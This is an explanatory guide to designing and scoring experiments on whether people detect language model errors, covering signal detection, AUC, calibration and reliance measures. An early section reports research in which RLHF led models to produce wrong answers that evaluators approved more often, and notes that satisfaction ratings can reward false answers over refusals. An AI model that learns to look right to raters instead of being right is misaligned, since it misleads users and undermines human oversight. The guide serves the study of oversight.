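# How to design experiments that measure whether people detect language model errors

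## What these experiments measure and how a single trial works

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Error-detection experiments measure whether people notice the wrong answers. Researchers show participants a mix of right and wrong answers from a model and record which ones the participants believe.

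The method comes from psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Around 2020, many researchers made the advisor an AI system, and later experiments used language models. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on various kinds of AI advice, most of them from 2023 to 2025. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and in 20 of the 22 the participants were lay people.

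### Why researchers need the measurement

Language models' wrong answers mislead people, but nobody knows how often. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so skill alone didn't protect them, but one incident can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Surveys can't measure the rate either, because people who believed a wrong answer don't know they have an error to report. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how users handle the false content that models produce ("hallucinations"), 68% of participants reported personal experience of it, 18% denied any, and 14% were unsure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being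 affected". In an experiment, the researcher knows which answers are wrong and can count the ones participants miss.

Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that better models make the measurement more necessary, because the errors that remain look more convincing. They do not test this claim.

This number also matters to regulators. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat human oversight as a primary safety mechanism. But a reviewer who approves a model's output adds safety only if she would have stopped a bad one. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overseers may rely on a system so heavily that they miss its errors, and training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. *Keeping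 an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer has to pick out the cues that point to a problem and can miss them through inattention or poor training.

Developers train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this in two small models of the time. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, depending on the set-up, although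 the outputs were barely more often correct. In one set-up with reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. These figures describe only those older models, but the reliability of a correctness rating still depends on the rater's ability to catch errors.

Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because people may prefer an answer they consider less accurate. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate true answers, false answers and refusals from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. A developer who trained a model on those satisfaction scores would reward false answers over honest refusals.

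Researchers also need to check the people who evaluate models. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers inserted false error marks into translations that raters were reviewing. On average, raters removed most of these marks, but a minority often left them in place. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that researchers should show that ratings measure something before combining them, though they focus on judgments of value rather than fact. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

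### One trial from start to finish

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with very simple trials. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The answer is no, because Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's about 440 million people, or about 48%.

Before anyone took part, the researchers used ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, to prepare "yes" and "no" responses to the questions. They attributed all of the responses to a fictional system called Theta. Their record of which responses were correct is the answer key. In each trial, a participant read a question and one of Theta's responses. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. The participant then answered yes or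 no herself, stated her confidence on a seven-point scale, and rated how well Theta had justified its answer. She could click the links, but the instructions asked her not to search the web. She then moved on to the next question without being told whether she had been right.

Researchers scored each trial by comparing the participant's answer with Theta's. When Theta wrongly responded "yes", a participant who also entered "yes" accepted the error, and one who entered "no" caught it. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions, four with a correct response from Theta and four with a wrong one, for a total of 2,464 judgments.

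Other researchers change the judgment step. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked for the probability that the model's answer was correct, and Nahar and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5. A graded judgment needs a cut-off before it can count as acceptance or rejection. Wen and colleagues let their evaluators choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% confidence and treated anything above 50% as approval. This convention adds rejections of both right and wrong answers, because evaluators who chose 50%, and so had no idea either way, were counted as rejecting the answer.

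The results depend on an accurate answer key, which is easy to make for yes/no questions. For short free-text answers, somebody has to decide whether the model's wording means the same as the reference answer. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4o and then people make this judgment, and the two agreed on 97% of the experiment's 336 questions, which leaves about ten where they differed. If the key had wrongly marked one of those answers correct, a participant who spotted the error would have been recorded as rejecting a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues compared each false answer with a reference by hand, then kept a question only if two other language models both judged that the false answer did not imply the true one.

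### Four outcomes and three rates

Each judgment lands in one of four cells. The counts below are invented, for 200 judgments of which half concern wrong answers.

| | Participant rejects | Participant accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is wrong | 40 (wrong answer caught) | 60 (wrong answer accepted) | 100 |
| Model's answer is correct | 10 (correct answer rejected) | 90 (correct answer accepted) | 100 |

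The catch rate is the share of wrong answers (the top row) that participants reject, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept, here 60%, so it always equals one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers (the bottom row) that they reject, here 10 out of 100, or 10%.

Kim and colleagues published real counts of this kind from a preliminary study in June 2024, in which 16 people worked through questions in open conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 9 of them. The first response was correct in 34 cases, and the participant agreed with it in 33. The catch rate was therefore 4 out of 13 (31%), the over-reliance rate 9 out of 13 (69%) and the false alarm rate 1 out of 34 (3%). Kim and colleagues offer these numbers only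 as context. With only 13 wrong answers, one more catch would have raised the catch rate by almost 8 points.

Names for these rates vary between papers, so readers can get a result backwards. In Wen and colleagues' paper, the "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the over-reliance rate), not the false alarm rate.

### Noticing, knowing and doubting

Three quite different groups, here called readers, knowers and doubters, could each produce a catch rate of 40%, so the rate alone doesn't show how well people notice errors. Researchers have used the word "detection" for what all three groups do.

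Readers who know nothing about the population of South America can still detect some errors by examining the response. In one version of Kim and colleagues' wrong response about Brazil, the explanation contradicted itself, so a careful reader could reject the answer without knowing any geography. Suppose readers reject 40 of 100 wrong answers because of flaws like this, and 10 of 100 correct answers because they happen to look odd.

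Knowers ignore the explanation and judge the response by what they already believed. Suppose 40% of the group know that the answer is no, 10% wrongly believe it is yes, and the other 50% have no idea and accept whatever the model says. The 40% then reject a wrong "yes", and the 10% reject a correct "no". These counts are exactly the same as the readers' counts, even though no knower detected anything in the response.

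Doubters reject two answers in five regardless of content.

| Invented group | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Right answers without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Knowers | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Doubters | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

A paper that reported only the share of wrong answers accepted would make all three groups look the same, at 60%. The false alarm rate shows that the doubters reject correct answers as readily as wrong ones. In the terms of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), they tend to reject advice in general and cannot tell good advice from bad. Statistics such as d′ and AUC measure that ability, called discrimination, separately from the threshold, which is how much suspicion a person needs before rejecting an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can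 hide a shift in the threshold, since two groups may make the same number of mistakes when one mostly accepts wrong answers and the other mostly rejects correct ones.

A single acceptance rate for right and wrong answers together doesn't measure whether people detect errors. In the first table participants accepted 150 of 200 answers, or 75%, but a group that blindly rejected every fourth answer would have the same rate. Raees and Papangelis found such an "agreement fraction" in 8 of their 22 studies and object to it for this reason. A combined score for good decisions can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", which credits people both for following correct AI advice and for overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised this score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the gain came from the trials on which the advice was correct.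 Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

Researchers need an unaided baseline to tell knowers from readers. This baseline, shown in the last column of the second table, is how well comparable participants answer the same questions without the model. Readers and doubters can only guess at a yes/no question, so half of them get it right. Of 100 knowers, 40 know the answer and 25 of the 50 who have no idea guess it, so 65 get it right. Kim and colleagues collected their baseline in a pilot study in which 50 people answered 32 candidate questions without help. The researchers kept the 12 questions that fewer than half got right.

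With questions that hard, prior knowledge cannot account for many catches, but it may account for some of the acceptances. If fewer than half of people answer a yes/no question correctly, most people choose the wrong answer, and a participant who already leaned towards "yes" on Brazil may not have been influenced by Theta's "yes". Ibrahim and colleagues raise this problem with agreement measures generally, because they do not distinguish a person who relied on the model from one who happened to think the same.

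Many researchers therefore record each participant's own answer before showing the model's, as in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. They can then define over-reliance more narrowly, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does, by counting only people who were right at first and switched to wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a similar count and found that AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. That figure is not comparable to the 69% in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, where the denominator was every wrong answer, regardless of what the participant had believed.

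When a question has more than two options, rejecting an answer also doesn't show that a participant knows a better one. Steyvers and colleagues had participants answer difficult multiple-choice questions after reading a response from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, both now old models. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

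### The choices a designer makes

Kim and colleagues could have designed almost every part of the Brazil trial differently. Anyone designing such an experiment has to make these decisions.

- The designer picks a statistic to report, which may be an acceptance rate, a measure of discrimination, or a measure of calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often answers are actually correct).
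- Participants need a task, such as answering the question themselves or rating the model's answer, and instructions that either warn them about errors or keep quiet.
- The wrong answers can be natural errors, which the model made of its own accord, or planted errors, which somebody made for the experiment.
- Somebody has to select the questions and find out what participants already know about them.
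- The share of wrong answers can be anything from a rare exception to half of what participants see, or more.
- Pay can depend on correct judgments or be the same for everyone, and participants may or may not learn after each trial whether they were right.
- Participants work with or without a time limit, and with or without permission to look things up.

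## Choosing the measure: acceptance rates, discrimination and calibration

Researchers usually use signal detection theory to measure discrimination separately from the threshold. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static, and one who called every blip a plane would never miss a plane, even without being able to tell the two apart.

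### Signal detection with the wrong answer as the signal

In error-detection experiments, the wrong answer takes the place of the plane. The theory assumes that each answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the participant. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some correct answers arouse more than some wrong ones. The participant rejects every answer that arouses more suspicion than a certain cut-off.

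In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong answers and another for correct answers, and both curves have the same spread (the equal-variance assumption). The distance between their centres, counted in standard deviations, is d′. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the point halfway between the centres. The two rates follow from these two numbers:

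catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair of equations for memory tests, in which the signal is an item that the person has seen before. An experimenter knows the rates and wants d′ and c, so she solves the equations for them. With z as the reverse of Φ (z of 84% is 1), she gets:

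d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A participant who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that a participant rejects an answer only when she is very suspicious of it, and a negative c means that she needs little suspicion. The invented readers and knowers of the previous section, who rejected 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, have a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. The doubters, who rejected 40% of both, have a d′ of 0. Because readers and knowers have the same scores, the designer still needs an unaided baseline to tell them apart.

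Now take two more invented groups, one trusting and one suspicious.

| Group | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10% | 39% | 61% | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Suspicious | 40% | 77% | 23% | 1.0 | −0.25 |

The trusting and suspicious groups separate wrong answers from correct ones equally well. Under equal variances, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.76 for both. A paper that reported only the over-reliance rates, 61% for the trusting group and 23% for the suspicious group, would make the suspicious group look far more able. The trusting group could match the other's catch rate by lowering its cut-off for rejecting an answer, but it would then reject four in ten correct answers.

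Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate doesn't remove the effect of the cut-off. The difference is 29 points in the trusting group and 37 in the suspicious one, so a change in the cut-off alone can look like a gain in ability.

The formulas fail when a participant catches every wrong answer or never rejects a correct one, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100%. The correction has a large effect in short experiments. Someone who perfectly judged the four wrong and four correct answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment would get corrected rates of 90% and 10%,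 which give a d′ of 2.56. With twenty answers of each kind, a perfect record would give a d′ of 3.96.

### Building an AUC from confidence ratings

Researchers can't tell from one catch rate and one false alarm rate whether the two bell curves have the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) warn in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They recommend asking for graded ratings, which let researchers measure discrimination without assuming curves of any particular shape.

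Suppose participants rate 100 wrong and 100 correct answers on a four-step scale. The counts are again invented.

| Rating of the model's answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (surely wrong) | 15 | 2 |
| 2 (probably wrong) | 25 | 8 |
| 3 (probably right) | 35 | 30 |
| 4 (surely right) | 25 | 60 |

The researcher treats each step as a possible cut-off. If only a rating of 1 counted as rejection, the catch rate would be 15% and the false alarm rate 2%. If 1 and 2 both counted, the rates would be 40% and 10%, and if 1, 2 and 3 counted, 75% and 40%. She plots these points with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the catch rate up the side, then joins them with straight lines from the bottom left corner to the top right. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 0.721. A group that guessed would produce the diagonal,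 with an area of 0.5.

Counting pairs gives the same AUC. There are 10,000 ways to pair one correct answer with one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in 5,820 pairs, and the ratings tie in 2,780. With half credit for ties, the total is 7,210 out of 10,000, or 0.721. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives ties no credit, which would lower the AUC in this example to 0.582. Applied literally to a coarse scale, the formula would also give guessing a score below 0.5.

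Coarse scales also lower the AUC because straight lines between points cut off part of a bowed curve, and they cut off more when there are fewer points. If the same participants could only have accepted or rejected, with the cut-off between 2 and 3, the straight-line AUC would be 0.65, whereas the equal-variance formula gives 0.77 for the same two rates. Before comparing AUCs from two papers, it's worth checking how many steps each rating scale had and how the researchers computed each area.

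### Calibration and the study by Steyvers and colleagues

Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Researchers usually summarize it with the expected calibration error. They sort judgments into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of judgments in its bin. If 60 of 100 judgments average 90% confidence but only 60% of them are correct, the gap is 30 points. If the other 40 average 50% confidence and 45% are correct, the gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

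In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured both discrimination and calibration, in people and in language models. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which all predate 2025, so the results describe older models.

The first two models answered 350 multiple-choice questions from ten school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They then had each model write an explanation of its answer.

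Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

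| | AUC: model's confidence | AUC: people, ordinary explanations | AUC: people, matched wording | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | Calibration error: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

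People who read ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Under equal variances, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32. At that level, someone who rejected one correct answer in ten would catch only about 17% of the wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so the models held information about their own errors that readers did not get from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. A more careful reader might not have closed it, because the explanations may not have contained the information.

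On the multiple-choice questions, people had far larger calibration errors than the models, mostly because they were overconfident in the answers. On trivia, the calibration errors were close (0.165 for people and 0.141 for GPT-4o), even though the discrimination gap was just as wide. A researcher who had measured only calibration might have concluded that people judged GPT-4o's trivia answers almost as well as the model did.

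Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the second experiment, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Statements of certainty strongly affected confidence. "I am not sure" lowered it and "I am sure" raised it, for every model and question type.

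The wording could therefore help if it matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this to get the "matched wording" figures in the table. They kept only the existing judgments in which the certainty of the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, rather than showing matched explanations to a new group. They also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to produce good AUC and calibration scores on the same data, which inflates the results. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the boundaries they tried gives an AUC of 0.649 instead of 0.694, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. A third experiment with 81 people and more natural wording gave similar gains (AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2), again with the matching done afterwards. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than the table implies.

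### What an AUC leaves out

An AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. A participant who rates every wrong answer 70% likely to be right and every correct answer 90% has a perfect AUC of 1. But if half the answers are wrong, her calibration error is 0.40, and if she acts on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, she will act on every wrong one. On the same answers, a participant who rates everything 50% has no calibration error and an AUC of 0.5.

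An AUC from an experiment doesn't measure the threshold at which people reject answers in ordinary life. Participants who have to put a probability on each answer may express doubts they would never act on at work. The threshold also changes with the share of wrong answers, so a catch rate from the laboratory doesn't apply in a setting where errors are rarer, even if discrimination stays the same.

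The AUC also depends on how the researcher combines participants' ratings. Suppose one person rates correct answers 90% and wrong answers 70%, while another rates them 50% and 30%. Each person has an AUC of 1. If the researcher pools their ratings, the AUC drops to 0.75 because the second person's ratings of correct answers (50%) fall below the first person's ratings of wrong ones (70%).

Pooled ratings can also show discrimination that no individual participant has. Suppose one participant rates every answer 80% and sees three correct answers for every wrong one, while another rates every answer 40% and sees one correct answer for every three wrong ones. Neither participant's ratings distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but their pooled AUC is 0.75. Steyvers and colleagues avoided both problems by computing the AUC separately for each participant and averaging the results. They had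 too few judgments per participant to do the same for calibration error, so they pooled the judgments for that measure.

An AUC also depends on the set of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the model's confidence would be spread evenly from low to high, which over-represented difficult questions. On the full set of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85% and its confidence had an AUC of 0.85. On the 336 questions they used, its accuracy was 63% and the AUC was 0.78. The human AUC would probably have been different on the full set too, though nobody measured it.

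### Team accuracy and appropriate reliance

Many researchers instead measure how often the person and the model together reach the right answer. An employer would care most about this number, but it is a poor measure of error detection because so much else affects it. The trusting and suspicious groups are equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, yet they score differently, and which group scores higher depends on how often the model is wrong. On yes/no questions, if half the model's answers are wrong, the trusting group ends up right 64.5% of the time and the suspicious group 68.5%. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the figures are 85% and 62%.

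People can also get better at spotting doubtful answers without getting more questions right. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Matched wording improved their discrimination, but their own answers were no more accurate, because people who doubted the model on a physics question had no better answer of their own.

"Appropriate reliance" measures can also take account of the answer that a participant gave before she saw the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of these measures:

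- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the advice was correct. It is the share of those cases in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her own answer.

Experiments need to measure both self-reliance and AI reliance, because someone who never changes her mind scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance, and someone who always follows the advice scores the reverse. Raees and Papangelis place ten of their 22 studies in the tradition that uses such measures, but find that researchers have not agreed on a common metric.

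These measures leave out every case in which the participant agreed with the model from the start. For example, if a participant gets wrong advice on 100 yes/no questions, she might already believe the same wrong answer on 40 of them and stick to it. On the other 60 she starts out right, and she keeps her answer on 45. Her self-reliance score, which measures how well she resists being misled, is 75% (45 of 60), but her catch rate, the share of all the errors that she rejects, is 45% (45 of 100). Leaving out cases of initial agreement can also leave very few trials. With four wrong answers per participant, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, someone who starts out right on half of them would have a self-reliance score based on two trials.

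*Beyond AI advice* shows how far these measures can diverge. It combines over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, deepfake videos, online reviews and other material with advice from an AI system. Most of these systems were not language models. When advice contradicted people's first judgment, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was correct. They mostly kept their first judgment in both cases. Using 80% as the catch rate and 66% as the false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.43, so discrimination was weak even though the catch rate was high.

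The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's judgment, decides whenever the two disagree. They simulated the second arrangement from decisions that people had made without advice. It stopped fewer errors than the first, and the tiebreakers went against wrong AI judgments only 47% of the time. But its team accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher overall, because the tiebreakers sided with correct AI judgments 71% of the time and the AI was correct in 77% of all cases.

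*Beyond AI advice* attributes the advice arrangement's poorer result to weak discrimination and to people relying too little on advice. The averages mainly support the second explanation. The tiebreakers' rates (47% and 29%) correspond to a d′ of about 0.48, only slightly above 0.43, but the threshold differs a great deal. This arithmetic is rough because it treats averages over ten very different datasets as if they came from one group of people.

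### A dispute over training people to spot false headlines

The best-documented case in which changing the measure overturned a conclusion comes from research on fake news. *Bad News* is a free browser game in which players learn the techniques of misinformation, such as impersonating people or floating conspiracy theories, by spreading it themselves. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. In studies of both games, participants rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and they typically found the false headlines less believable afterwards. The researchers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. However, one paper left the true headlines out of its main analysis, and another did not report them.

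Modirrousta-Galian and Higham built ROC curves from the ratings in five of these papers. In one experiment with 96 players, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that chance could easily explain, while the players became clearly more willing to call any headline false. The other experiments mostly followed the same pattern. Across all of them, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations in groups that played one of the games and by 0.09 in control groups, which played Tetris or did nothing, a difference that chance could also explain. The shift towards calling everything false was 0.57 standard deviations with the games and 0.16 without them, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

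The average ratings misled the original researchers for the same reason as in the earlier example of the trusting and suspicious groups. When people lower their cut-off for rejecting an item, their rejection rate can rise more for false items than for true ones (38 points against 30 in that example) even though they discriminate no better between the two.

The largest dataset, with 13,564 players, was an exception, because its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the rise to the headlines. The researchers had invented the false ones, whereas the true ones concerned major news that many players already knew, so only the ratings of the false headlines could change much. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known.

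Supporters of the games have replied with a larger analysis that also uses signal detection theory. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and training videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford finds this fairly convincing, but notes that all the data come from the supporters' own research group. If their false headlines share some unrealistic giveaway, combining 33 experiments would not correct for it.

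In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested whether differences between headline sets could explain an unusually large gain in discrimination (0.45 standard deviations) in an earlier study of 1,002 people in India. Everyone in that study had rated one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards. If the second set was easier, people would have seemed to learn even from a useless game. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or in general suspicion. But they had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2, which is the size of most gains reported in other studies of the game.

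The games may therefore still have a small benefit, and adding practice with feedback may increase it, as the title of *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, claims. Both sides now separate discrimination from general suspicion, so they disagree mostly about which headlines to use. An experiment that tests a warning about language model errors on wrong answers alone cannot separate the two.

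### What to report as a minimum

The raw counts of wrong answers rejected and accepted, and of correct answers rejected and accepted, matter most. Readers can use these four numbers to compute the catch rate, the false alarm rate, d′ and c, whichever measures the paper emphasises. It would be enough to write "participants rejected 40 of 100 wrong answers and 10 of 100 correct ones (d′ = 1.03, c = 0.77)" and include margins of error that allow for each participant having judged several answers. If the researchers corrected rates of 0% or 100%, they should say how.

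If participants gave graded ratings, the paper should report how many wrong and correct answers received each rating. It should also report the AUC, how the calculation treated ties, and whether the researchers computed it for each participant or pooled everyone's ratings. Average confidence should be reported alongside the model's accuracy on the same questions, because the AUC doesn't show whether participants were overconfident.

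Papers that report how often participants switch to good advice or resist bad advice should give the number of trials behind each percentage and the number excluded because the participant and the model agreed from the start. Every paper should also report the unaided baseline.

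## Deciding what participants do with the answers and what they are told to look for

A participant can reject a wrong answer by giving it a low rating, pressing a button marked "incorrect", keeping her own answer, or leaving the wrong detail out of something she is writing. Researchers count all of these as detecting the error, but the same person might do one and not another.

| Task | What counts as a catch | What it misses |
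|---|---|---|
| Rate the answer's accuracy | A rating below a cut-off that the researcher chooses | Whether she would have acted on her doubt |
| Accept or reject the answer | A rejection | How sure she was, and why she rejected it |
| Answer first, see the model's answer, then revise | A final answer that differs from the model's wrong one | How she behaves when she hasn't thought about the question beforehand |
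| Use the model for a larger job | The error is missing from the finished work | Errors she noticed but kept, and errors she left out without noticing |

### Ratings and verdicts

Graded ratings carry more information than verdicts, but they may measure something other than accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several language models' responses in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. A participant may therefore rate a wrong answer four out of five because it is well organised. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did, makes this less likely than asking about quality.

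When participants give verdicts, the designer has to decide how to score "unsure" responses. Suppose participants reject 40 of 100 wrong answers, accept 40 and are unsure about 20. They also reject 10 of 100 correct answers, accept 70 and are unsure about 20. If "unsure" counts as acceptance, the catch rate is 40%, the false alarm rate is 10% and d′ is 1.03. If it counts as rejection, which is how Wen and colleagues treated a confidence of 50%, the rates are 60% and 30% and d′ is 0.78. Some researchers score "not sure" as a mistake on both right and wrong answers. A reader who then counted every mistake on a correct answer as a false alarm would get rates of 40% and 30% and a d′ of 0.27. It's safest to report the unsure responses separately.

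Without an "I don't know" option, unsure participants have to guess, and the experiment can't show whether the model makes people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with film questions that were hard for people and likely to make a language model invent an answer, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants who could consult the model were less willing to answer "I don't know" than participants without it, even when its advice was wrong.

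### Answering first and revising afterwards

Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recorded the participant's own answer first, which changes the behaviour under study. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to reason about the problem before seeing the advice. Answering first therefore gives every participant a mild treatment against over-reliance. The measured over-reliance rate may be lower than among people who read the model's answer before thinking about the question, as most chatbot users presumably do.

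Revisions are also hard to interpret. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of 1.13. Yet they revised their own scores about equally often, 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% after a correct score.

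A researcher who had recorded only revisions might have concluded that the experts hardly noticed the difference. Dong and colleagues infer that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who sees a bad score and keeps her own has usually done the right thing. The useful measure is how often people move towards the wrong advice. A designer who also wants to know whether they doubted the advice has to ask them separately.

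### When nobody asks whether the answer is right

Participants who rate, accept or revise answers know they must judge each one. People rarely work like that outside the laboratory. Levine's (2014) truth-default theory is that people generally presume that what others tell them is honest. Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom consider whether a message is true unless prompted. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends the theory to AI and argues that without a trigger people do not think about truthfulness at all. The theory concerns communication between people, and its extension to AI is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the question "Is this correct?" is clearly a trigger.

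Suppose people who use a chatbot at work stop to consider the truth of one answer in ten. They reject 40% of the wrong answers they consider and 10% of the correct ones, so overall they reject 4% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. An experimenter who asked them to judge every answer would report a catch rate of 40%, ten times the rate at work, and a d′ of 1.03 instead of 0.58, even though they judge answers equally well in both settings. The real gap is probably smaller, because people are more likely to stop when they see a contradiction or an implausible number, and wrong answers contain more of those.

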